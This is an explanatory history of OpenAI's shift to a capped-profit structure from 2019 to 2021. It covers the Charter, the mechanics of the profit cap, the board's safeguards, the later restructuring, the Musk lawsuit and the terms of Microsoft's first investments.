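# OpenAI's turn to commerce, 2019–2021, and the departures that founded Anthropic

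## What was OpenAI before 2019, and what had it promised?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hoped-for AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, benefits everyone. Between March 2019 and September 2020, its leaders created a for-profit company under the nonprofit, took $1 billion from Microsoft, began selling access to GPT-3, and licensed that model to Microsoft. GPT-3 is a language model, a program that writes text by learning to predict it. Starting in December 2020, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left along with his sister Daniela and about ten colleagues. Most of them founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI.

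One common account is that the OpenAI staff who worried about AI's dangers lost out to those who wanted to sell it. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a stake in whether people believe it. Testing that account requires knowing what OpenAI had committed to before 2019, and how firmly.

### A billion dollars, mostly on paper

Sam Altman, then president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, had proposed the idea in an email earlier in 2015. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which criticizes OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the email. Altman thought that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit.

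In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described its research as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, were co-chairs. Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine-learning researcher, was research director. OpenAI said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. It also expected to work with companies to "research and deploy new technologies". The copy of the announcement posted that day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) says AI should be spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", but the copy now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". The omission may have been a routine edit, but the earlier wording shows that openness had a stated limit from the first day.

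The backers, who included Musk, Altman, Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon Web Services, had "committed $1 billion", a figure Musk proposed. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, according to the account that OpenAI (2024) gave after Musk sued the company, but Musk told them to name a far larger sum "to avoid sounding hopeless" and said he would cover whatever others did not. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from everyone else, or roughly $135 million in all. Musk testified in April 2026 that he gave $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), although in 2023 he had claimed $100 million. In July 2019, Kahn (2019) still wrote in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* that wealthy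 backers had "endowed" OpenAI with $1 billion.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-making organization, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who was to oversee safety and governance jointly with one other board member.

### Musk's exit

On 20 February 2018 OpenAI (2018) announced that Musk would leave the board but continue to donate and advise. It said his departure would remove a potential future conflict of interest, since Tesla was doing more AI work.

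Emails that OpenAI (2024) published in December show that its founders were discussing a for-profit, and fighting over who would control it, well before OpenAI created one. In July 2017 Brockman wrote that the nonprofit should run until the end of the year, followed by a for-profit combining AI research and hardware. Musk and the others then negotiated terms for some weeks. Musk proposed that he appoint four directors to a board of roughly twelve, with one seat each for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told him that the arrangement could give him absolute control over AGI. Nine minutes later he replied that they could start something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm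 commitment to stay. Altman wrote back that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" By OpenAI's account, Musk next proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, and left when the others refused.

Musk, by contrast, testified that the others went back on what they had agreed and really wanted a for-profit in which they owned as much as possible, Bloomberg reports. No court has settled the matter. An Oakland jury rejected his lawsuit in May 2026, but it found that he had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). OpenAI also chose which emails to publish, and did so during the litigation, so its commentary on them deserves some suspicion. It is harder to dispute that OpenAI's founders were planning a for-profit some twenty months before they announced one.

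### Why the research got expensive

The founders decided OpenAI needed more money because they had come to believe that AI would need more computing power ("compute"). Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are programs containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training process tunes by running through examples. Scaling means making such a system more capable by using more parameters, data and compute. The compute needed for training is roughly the work per example times the number of examples. For many kinds of network, the work per example grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so using ten times the parameters and ten times the data takes about a hundred times the compute.

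In June 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk why computing power had become a problem for OpenAI. Previously, a large cluster of chips let a laboratory run many experiments at once but could not speed up a single big one, so a university group could still compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to join hundreds of chips together on one experiment, which could now be a hundred times bigger and take about the same time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times as a result. A month later he asked to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially each year, though he believed that AGI might need less than $10 billion in hardware.

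In May 2018, OpenAI made the trend public in *AI and compute* (2018), which reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. At the traditional pace of computer chips, one doubling every two years, it would have grown sevenfold. The post's chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, runs from an image-recognition system to a Go-playing system, and its individual estimates aim only to be right within a factor of two or three. The post estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars. At constant chip prices, two more years of tenfold annual growth would have raised that to hundreds of millions. Chips were getting cheaper, but not that quickly, and in July Carey (2018) pointed out that experiments growing so fast would soon become unaffordable.

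Donations were not going to pay for the research OpenAI wanted to do. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the people he had been talking to had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. A running log of the 2026 trial, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, reports Altman's testimony that OpenAI lived "on a shoestring" after Musk suspended his donations. It also records that OpenAI raised just under $50 million in 2018 against a goal of $100 million. Yet in December 2018 Altman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth". If both statements are right, OpenAI turned to investors because it wanted to do research on a scale that no charity had paid for, not because it was about to close.

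### The Charter

In his January email, Brockman also wrote that to keep the "moral high ground", OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit and should not be willing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". About ten weeks later, OpenAI published its Charter, the statement of principles by which people have judged it ever since. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported on the Charter on 10 April. The Charter includes the worry about a race but does not promise that OpenAI will remain a nonprofit.

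The text, which OpenAI keeps on its website, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI would try to build such systems itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build them safely and for everyone's benefit. The commitments come under four headings.

Under the heading on broadly distributed benefits, OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over AGI for the good of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It says its primary fiduciary duty (the obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own) is to humanity. It also expects to need "substantial resources" and promises to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could get in the way of broad benefit, wording that leaves plenty of room for investors.

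Under long-term safety, OpenAI commits itself to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to getting other laboratories to adopt it. This section also contains the promise about rivals, discussed in the next paragraphs. Under technical leadership, OpenAI says it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy on safety and policy would not be enough. This surprises people who expect a safety document to call for restraint. Under cooperative orientation, OpenAI undertakes to work with other institutions and to provide public goods. In 2018 that included publishing most of its research, but it expected to publish less later because of safety and security concerns, so anyone who had joined because of the 2015 announcement had fair notice that OpenAI would become less open.

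The promise about rivals is usually called the merge-and-assist clause. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. So it promised that if a "value-aligned", "safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

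This is a striking thing for a laboratory to promise, and also a narrow one. A reckless rival does not trigger it, however close to AGI it gets. Nor does a careful rival that is five years away. The two-year test is an example of a trigger and not a definition, and OpenAI named nobody to decide whether a project is value-aligned or what its odds are. Nothing in the clause obliges OpenAI to slow down while it is itself in the lead. The word "merge" does not occur in it either: that came in March 2019, when OpenAI (2019) described itself as willing to merge with a value-aligned organization even if its investors got reduced payouts or none. (The promise may by now be a historical one. According to a comparison on Index.vn, a newer statement of OpenAI's principles leaves out stepping aside for a rival.)

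### The people, and what they meant by safety

By March 2019 Altman was chief executive, Brockman was chairman and chief technology officer, and Sutskever was chief scientist. All three sat on the nonprofit's board. Dario Amodei, who has a doctorate in biophysics, had come from Google in mid-2016, became research director, and then became vice president of research in late 2019. Brockman, who knew Daniela Amodei from Stripe, recruited her to OpenAI, where she worked on recruiting and engineering management and co-led the language-model project with the researcher Alec Radford. These career details come from a 2026 Wall Street Journal account by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, reprinted by To Vima. The account draws on interviews with people at both companies and also describes years of quarrels among the leaders. Jack Clark was strategy and communications director and spoke for OpenAI on policy.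 Paul Christiano, a researcher, led work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

In 2016 Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a group house in San Francisco with her and her brother Dario. Open Philanthropy disclosed the engagement when it wrote up the 2017 grant, along with the fact that Dario was one of its technical advisers. Karnofsky and Daniela had married by the time she joined OpenAI, where she and Dario were both managers. The Amodeis could therefore reach the board through a family member, who was also the director with a brief for safety.

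"Safety" at OpenAI covered several kinds of work. In his April 2018 testimony to Congress, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) described AI safety as the study of keeping increasingly powerful systems "predictable and interpretable" as they act with more autonomy, which is close to alignment research. He also spoke about misuse. OpenAI had helped write a report on how malicious people might repurpose AI, for example to automate hacking or to turn cleaning robots into bomb carriers. Finally, he argued for policy work on shared norms among developers and government measurement of AI progress.

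In a March 2019 post, OpenAI sorted its staff of about 100 into capabilities, safety and policy. It used "safety" to mean only alignment, but in the same post it also listed dangers such as people subverting deployed systems and an economy that grows out of control without improving lives. An AI product can make misuse more likely without affecting the alignment problem, so two people who both cared about safety could disagree about whether to launch it.

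Some of the people at OpenAI who were most worried about powerful AI were also building its larger models, which added to the computing bill that OpenAI needed investors to pay. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) attributes the 2018 compute analysis to Dario Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez. They concluded from the growth they had measured that it was "critical to start addressing both safety and malicious use of AI today". Amodei's team then produced GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages for fear of misuse, and the much larger GPT-3.

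The main events of the next two years were these:

- 11 March 2019: OpenAI announces OpenAI LP, a company that can take investment and that the nonprofit's board controls.
- 22 July 2019: Microsoft announces that it will invest $1 billion.
- 5 November 2019: OpenAI releases the largest version of GPT-2.
- 28 May 2020: OpenAI researchers publish the GPT-3 paper.
- 11 June 2020: OpenAI opens its API, through which customers' software can use its models for a fee.
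- 22 September 2020: OpenAI licenses GPT-3 to Microsoft.
- 29 December 2020: OpenAI announces Dario Amodei's departure.
- January 2021: Christiano leaves OpenAI.
- 28 May 2021: Anthropic announces its first large funding round, of $124 million.

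## How did the capped-profit company work, and what did it protect?

Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose* explains that OpenAI was a nonprofit corporation with no owners or shareholders, so an investor could not buy a share of it. On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money. The original charity, which it now called OpenAI Nonprofit, would stay in control. Each investor's return would stop at an agreed multiple of their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI called this a "capped-profit" company.

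### Owners, managers and staff

A limited partnership has a general partner, who runs the business, and limited partners, who share in the profits but do not manage the business. OpenAI LP's limited partners were its investors and employees. The first investors included the venture-capital firm Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. The general partner was another company, OpenAI GP LLC, which the nonprofit owned outright. According to *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024), the nonprofit's board controlled the general partner, which controlled the partnership. The general partner also managed another subsidiary, OpenAI LLC, in which Microsoft became a minority owner.

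When OpenAI set up the partnership, the nonprofit handed over some of its assets. OpenAI's lawyers described the exchange in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, who oversees charities in the state. In return for the assets, they wrote, the nonprofit received a capped stake, like an investor's, equal to the assets' fair market value according to an independent valuation. It also held the residual stake, the right to whatever remained once everybody else had reached their cap.

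Most of OpenAI's staff, including the safety and policy teams, now worked for the partnership and could hold something like startup equity in it. So people who worked on safety could now profit from OpenAI's commercial success, up to a limit. The nonprofit kept its board, its educational programs and some policy initiatives.

OpenAI had a financial reason as well as a principled one to keep the nonprofit in control, because control helped protect the nonprofit's tax exemption. In a case about a hospital charity, a federal appeals court had written that courts will presume a partnership mainly serves a charity's purpose if the charity keeps control. Aprill and colleagues, specialists in nonprofit and tax law, found that OpenAI had gone beyond what the tax rules required. The partnership agreement ruled out activities that would endanger the exemption and required the partnership to deal with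 the nonprofit on market terms or on terms that favored the nonprofit.

### What the directors owed, and who could vote

OpenAI LP's primary fiduciary obligation was to advance the Charter's aims. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that this came first, even if it cost them their whole stake. OpenAI warned them in a large purple box at the top of the paperwork that the partnership "may never make a profit" and had no obligation to make one. The general partner could put all the cash back into research without owing them anything. OpenAI went further in its agreement with investors in OpenAI LLC, advising them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

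Shareholders in an ordinary company might complain that the directors were neglecting their interests if the board held back a valuable model for a year of safety tests. Investors in OpenAI LP had given up that complaint in advance. But the board still decided how much testing, if any, the mission required.

OpenAI therefore added two rules about the directors. Only a minority of them could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time, and only those without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the mission. These included decisions about payouts to investors and employees.

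The board had eight members in March 2019: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever from the staff, and Karnofsky, Hoffman, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Sue Yoon from outside. (The copy of the announcement now on OpenAI's website lists Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's companies, instead of Yoon, and dates that list to 11 March 2019, but TechCrunch and Nonprofit Quarterly both named Yoon in 2019.) With eight directors, at most three could hold stakes, so at least five could vote on a payout.

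The rules had gaps. OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a question involved a conflict, or whether Hoffman counted as having a stake if his charitable foundation held one. A director with no stake could still depend on the partnership for a salary.

The hardest test of the board's control came in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. Investors in a normal company can usually influence such decisions through board seats or voting rights, but OpenAI's investors could not (Fortune, 2023). The safeguard worked formally, but almost all of the employees backed Altman, Microsoft offered him a job, and he was chief executive again within days. Whatever the employees' motives, the board's power to dismiss him was limited because the whole staff could leave with him. Aprill and colleagues suggest that the employees' protest would have meant more if they had not stood to gain from a company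 worth $80–90 billion. OpenAI's lawyers call a similar charge "outrageous" and say there is no reason to doubt that the support was genuine.

### The arithmetic of the cap

The cap limited the total that each investor could ever receive, not the company's profits. Suppose an investor puts in *I* with a cap of *c* times the investment, and their share of the profits without a cap would be *V*. The investor gets the smaller of *V* and *cI*, and the nonprofit gets any part of *V* above *cI*.

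For investors in the first round, *c* was 100. Someone who put in $10 million could therefore get back at most $1 billion:

| Investor's share without a cap | Growth | Investor receives | Excess to the nonprofit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | 5 times | $50 million | nothing |
| $500 million | 50 times | $500 million | nothing |
| $1 billion | 100 times | $1 billion | nothing |
| $3 billion | 300 times | $1 billion | $2 billion |
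| $100 billion | 10,000 times | $1 billion | $99 billion |

The cap has no effect until an investment has grown a hundredfold, and until then the investor has the same reasons to want profits as any other. It takes most of the money only when the returns are enormous. OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to its investors and staff. Brockman said that in that case "all but a fraction is returned to the world", a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz later quoted against the company in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* (2025). Altman justified the cap in 2020 by saying that if OpenAI built AGI, it might capture an almost unlimited amount of value, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have" (quoted in Not For Private Gain).

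OpenAI negotiated the cap with each limited partner, although people often describe it as a single figure of 100. The company said only that it expected lower multiples in later rounds. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on a discussion forum, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently meaning the cap for new investors. If his account is right, the multiples did fall. With a cap of nine, the investor whose $10 million would have grown to $3 billion keeps $90 million, and the nonprofit gets $2.91 billion.

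### The objections of 2019

On the day OpenAI announced the first cap, a hundredfold return, TechCrunch reported that some people thought the company "limited" in name only, and suggested that a multiple of 10 or 20 would have been enough. OpenAI defended the cap by saying that the first investors were taking a very large risk. Sutskever added in a comment on Reddit that OpenAI could not stay at the cutting edge "without us massively increasing our compute investment". His comment explains why OpenAI needed investors, but not why they needed a hundredfold return. The later single-digit caps fit OpenAI's argument about risk reasonably well, since investors usually accept lower returns when a company looks safer.

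Ruth McCambridge of Nonprofit Quarterly made the more basic objection that OpenAI had "switched sectors willy-nilly". She joked that letting some directors hold stakes should be called "partial inurement". Inurement is the legal term for a charity's earnings going to insiders, which US tax law forbids. In 2025, OpenAI's lawyers answered this kind of complaint by arguing that a charity may pursue its mission through a business that benefits employees and investors. They gave the example of the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the company that makes the Firefox browser.

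The lawyers' answer is fairly strong legally. OpenAI Nonprofit never stopped being a charity, and Aprill and colleagues agree that charities may create for-profit subsidiaries to raise capital. The comparison with Mozilla is weaker than it looks, though, because the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its company and has no outside investors to satisfy. McCambridge was also right about the substance in one respect, since most of the people and nearly all of the research had moved to an organization that owed investors a return.

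Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher outside OpenAI, wrote a cautious defense, *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, the day after the announcement and published it later. He took seriously the critics' worries that OpenAI, having changed its structure once, might do so again, that the cap could go from 100 to 1,000, and that directors with stakes might use their wealth to dominate the others.

He supported the change anyway. He reasoned that if AGI could arrive soon by combining a lot of computing power with a few new ideas, OpenAI needed money to have any influence over it, and investors needed a reason to provide that money. If not, some investors would lose money on interesting research, which did not trouble him much. He also thought a for-profit company could care about catastrophic risks, because "you can't make money if you're dead."

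Irpan thought that the two sides were talking past each other. OpenAI's defenders kept explaining its reasoning to critics who already understood it but doubted that OpenAI believed it. These critics suspected that talk of AGI was a cover for raising money. Irpan, who put the chance of AGI by 2045 at only 10%, believed that OpenAI was sincere. But he accepted that outsiders had no obligation to trust a company whose behavior looked, from a distance, much like that of earlier companies that had oversold themselves. He had also asked what would stop the cap from changing, which OpenAI's sincerity could not settle, and OpenAI did not answer him.

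### How staff and directors responded

Jack Clark told TechCrunch that the company had been "talking to everyone involved for more than a year about this" and that the change was not much of a shift internally. Irpan saw current and former employees on Twitter describe a lot of internal discussion, and everyone who spoke up was cautiously supportive. He noted that this sample was obviously biased, since unhappy employees have good reasons not to tweet about their employer.

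Some early recruits might have felt misled. Altman had told them that OpenAI would remain a pure nonprofit, and programmers took large pay cuts to work there, according to a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16* (2026).

The investigation also contains the best evidence of dissent on the board. During the conversion, Karnofsky objected that the deal severely undervalued the nonprofit, saying, "I can't do that in good faith." Notes from the time record him voting against the new structure. A lawyer for the board then said that a dissenting vote "might be a flag to investigate further", and the minutes listed his vote as an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI told the magazine that several employees remember him abstaining, and it provided the minutes.

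Minutes are normally more reliable than memory, but they are weak evidence when the accusation is that someone altered them. In both versions, though, the director responsible for safety did not vote for the structure. He reportedly objected to the price, not the danger, because he thought the charity was giving up too much for too little. OpenAI's lawyers say an independent valuation supported the price. The director and the lawyers may both be right, because a valuation of an AI laboratory in 2019 depended almost entirely on how likely the valuer thought it was to build AGI.

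### Which safeguards were binding

OpenAI presented the new company as a package of protections, but they did not all have the same legal standing.

| Safeguard | Form it took in 2019 | Who could enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit control of the company | Ownership of the general partner, plus the partnership agreement | The nonprofit's board, and state attorneys general through their authority over that board |
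| Mission and Charter ahead of profit | Agreement that every investor and employee signed | The same |
| Cap on each investor's return | Terms that OpenAI negotiated with each investor | The nonprofit, which owned the excess |
| Limit on directors' stakes; conflict voting | Rules that OpenAI described in its announcement | Other directors, and attorneys general if a director was disloyal to the charity |
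| Lower caps in later rounds | An expectation | Nobody |
| Merging with a careful rival, even at investors' expense | A stated willingness, based on the Charter | Disputed |

The last row is disputed because the signed agreements gave the principles of the Charter priority over profit. Not For Private Gain (2025), in a follow-up letter about OpenAI's restructuring plans, told the attorneys general of California and Delaware that they could enforce both OpenAI's mission and its Charter. But the attorneys general would have found it hard to prove a breach of the promise about rivals, which was loosely worded. The agreements did clearly stop investors from objecting if the board chose to keep that promise.

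Aprill and colleagues are less hopeful about enforcement generally. Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, had the most direct authority over the board, but it is "remarkably hands-off" with nonprofits. California could protect charitable assets located there but could not decide who sat on the board. A director, or perhaps an ousted director, might be able to sue the other directors. The Internal Revenue Service requires a charity to have a valid charitable purpose, but generally does not require it to keep its original one. Staff and members of the public probably could not sue, and even an official with the power to act would have no simple way to measure whether the company was putting its mission first.

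OpenAI also did not promise to keep the structure. In the announcement, it said that it might "update our implementation as the world changes". If it did, the law would still require the nonprofit's existing assets to serve charitable purposes. The nonprofit therefore could not lawfully give away its rights to future profits, but it could exchange them for something of equal value. Karnofsky's complaint about the price mattered because, if the board bargained away the cap, the public's main protection was the requirement that the nonprofit get a fair deal for it.

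California's attorney general may have learned of the new company late. OpenAI's lawyers say OpenAI reported the change to that office, and the filing they cite is dated 30 November 2020, about twenty months after the announcement.

### How the caps ended

In 2023, The Information and The Economist partly answered Irpan's question about the cap when they reported that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* notes that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. At this rate, a 100x cap would double in about four years and pass 1,000x after thirteen increases. An investment that started below the cap and grew by less than 20% a year would never reach it.

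In September 2024 news broke that Altman planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI abandoned that part of the plan on 5 May 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general and with civic leaders. The nonprofit would keep control of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. But the caps would be removed, and everyone would have stock instead. In a letter published by OpenAI (2025), Altman said the caps had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many successful AGI companies.

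Altman's explanation is incomplete. If competition meant that no single company would make astronomical profits, investors would rarely reach the caps and have little reason to mind them. Yet OpenAI's lawyers told California that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the existing structure, and that those who did invest had made near-term changes a condition. The lawyers blamed the lack of "traditional and easy-to-understand equity". That may have been the whole reason, or investors may also have thought they could reach the caps.

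Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said she would check whether the nonprofit kept "appropriate control" under the new plan, Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) reported. The final plan took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, a stake worth about $130 billion according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation also got a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Transformer noted that OpenAI had not said how many shares.

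Whether this was a fair exchange depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that the old caps would have stopped at about $272 billion in total. If that is right, the nonprofit would have received everything above $272 billion under the old terms, and it now gets 26% of the whole. Leaving aside the warrant, its former capped stake and any later dilution, it does better under the new terms only if OpenAI pays out less than about $370 billion in all. At $1 trillion, it would get $260 billion instead of $728 billion. The nonprofit therefore gave up most in the enormous outcomes, which were the reason for having a cap. Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have left it with more than half of the shares.

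Control changed less than ownership did. The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. But at the time of the change, all but one of the Foundation's directors also joined the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The Foundation's board now includes Paul Christiano, OpenAI's former alignment lead.

The duty to put the mission first survives in a narrower form. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance its purpose against shareholders' returns. Not For Private Gain had warned in May that only large shareholders could sue directors for neglecting the purpose, and none had done so in any reported case. Jennings secured a stricter rule for safety and security, where OpenAI's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can also halt the release of a model. On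 other questions, such as who benefits from AGI, directors now weigh investors' interests against the mission, which the 2019 agreements did not allow.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk sued in 2024 to undo all of this, claiming that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. A charitable trust here means a binding obligation to use donated money for the purpose the donor gave it for. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Altman and OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever.

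On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had filed his claims too late. The cut-off dates for his three counts were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk had testified that he didn't understand the full extent of the change until 2022. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the for-profit company and Microsoft's first investment had been public knowledge since 2019.

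The jury's role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its findings as the court's own and dismissed the claims "as untimely". *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reported that she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Musk said he would appeal. Goldman reports that the judge suggested this would be difficult because the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact.

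The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity. It had heard evidence on both sides. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, two law professors, Hemel of New York University and Coates of Harvard, told the court they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit company. But Brockman had written in his journal in November 2017 that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit if it was going to become a benefit corporation a few months later. The judge had cited that entry when she allowed the case to go to trial.

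The verdict also did not settle whether a donor can bring such a case. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* explains that, under the conventional view, the state is responsible for enforcing a charity's obligations. California's attorney general had declined to join Musk's suit.

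## What did Microsoft get for its first billion dollars?

The companies announced Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI on 22 July 2019, but most of the terms stayed private until Musk's lawsuit brought contracts, emails and memos into court.

Microsoft and OpenAI announced in a joint press release (Microsoft, 2019) and a post by Brockman (OpenAI, 2019) that Microsoft would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI would move its work to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider. The two companies would jointly build new supercomputing technology in Azure. Microsoft would also be OpenAI's "preferred partner" for commercializing what it made. Bass (2019) reported in *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk’s OpenAI* that the money went to OpenAI LP, but that OpenAI said the partnership was with the whole organization.

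Brockman wrote that OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". For years, the companies' agreement included a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause from that 2019 wording to its apparent end in April 2026. The clause fits the Charter, because it let a company profit from OpenAI's early work without owning the AGI that OpenAI existed to build. But Microsoft could still commercialize technology short of AGI, which included everything OpenAI had in 2019.

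### What the contracts added

The judge's January 2026 order sending Musk's case to trial, published by FindLaw as *Elon Musk, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel Altman, et al., Defendants*, describes two agreements behind the announcement. The first gave Microsoft a convertible limited partnership interest, which it could later exchange for another kind of stake, with rights to OpenAI LP's profits up to $20 billion. The second made Microsoft the exclusive supplier of cloud computing to both the nonprofit and the company. It also gave Microsoft an exclusive one-year license to commercialize one of their models, which the order does not name. During that year OpenAI could not make the model open source, meaning free for anyone to use and modify.

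That license is hard to reconcile with what Brockman told Kahn two days after the announcement. He said OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" and would refuse if a license went against its mission. He may have meant that OpenAI could choose which model to license, but it had already agreed to license one.

Brockman also said that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake and was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board, which it had not taken up. The technology news site GeekWire, which went through more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, found that Microsoft also had an option to invest a second billion dollars and approval rights over OpenAI's most important decisions.

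### Cash, credit and the cap

Nobody has published a breakdown of the $1 billion into cash and cloud credit. Kahn called it a "cash investment" and expected some of it to return to Microsoft as cloud purchases. According to the news item *Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI*, Nadella told the *New York Times* that much of it would return that way. When Microsoft invested again in January 2023, two people familiar with that deal told Fortune (2023) that much of its value would come as Azure computing, "as with Microsoft's previous investment". They may have meant the 2019 investment or one from 2021 that the companies had kept quiet.

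Whether Microsoft paid in cash or Azure credit made little difference to its real outlay, because OpenAI had agreed to buy its cloud computing only from Microsoft. Suppose that OpenAI spent $700 million of the money on Azure, and that each dollar's worth of computing cost Microsoft 60 cents to supply. Microsoft's real outlay would then be $420 million for the computing plus the remaining $300 million, or $720 million, whether the $700 million was paid as cash or as credit. Cash did have one advantage for OpenAI, which could use it to pay salaries.

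In 2019 OpenAI would not disclose the limit on Microsoft's return. The court order gives it for each of Microsoft's first three investments:

| Date | Investment | Most Microsoft could receive | Multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | 6 at first |

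Microsoft accepted a fifth of the multiple that OpenAI had given its first investors four months earlier. The 2021 figure fits Altman's remark that year about caps in single digits, and the last row confirms, at least for Microsoft, press reports of a cap that would grow by 20% a year. The three limits add up to $92 billion, which is what Microsoft would earn if OpenAI reached every cap. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of exactly that amount in a January 2023 memo to the board, GeekWire reported from the trial.

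When Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, saw the cap in July 2019, she emailed Nadella and other executives that it was larger than 90% of public companies, and so neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to make most of its money from Azure if OpenAI succeeded. The cap applied only to Microsoft's returns as an investor, not to its revenue from selling OpenAI computing, which OpenAI had to pay for long before it had any profits to share.

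### How Microsoft changed its mind

OpenAI wanted the deal because it needed more computing power than donors would pay for, which was also why it had created the partnership. Brockman wrote that the most obvious way to cover the cost was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". A license would let Microsoft handle sales while OpenAI did the research. Kahn added that many of OpenAI's competitors belonged to companies with large cloud businesses, and so did not pay market rates for servers.

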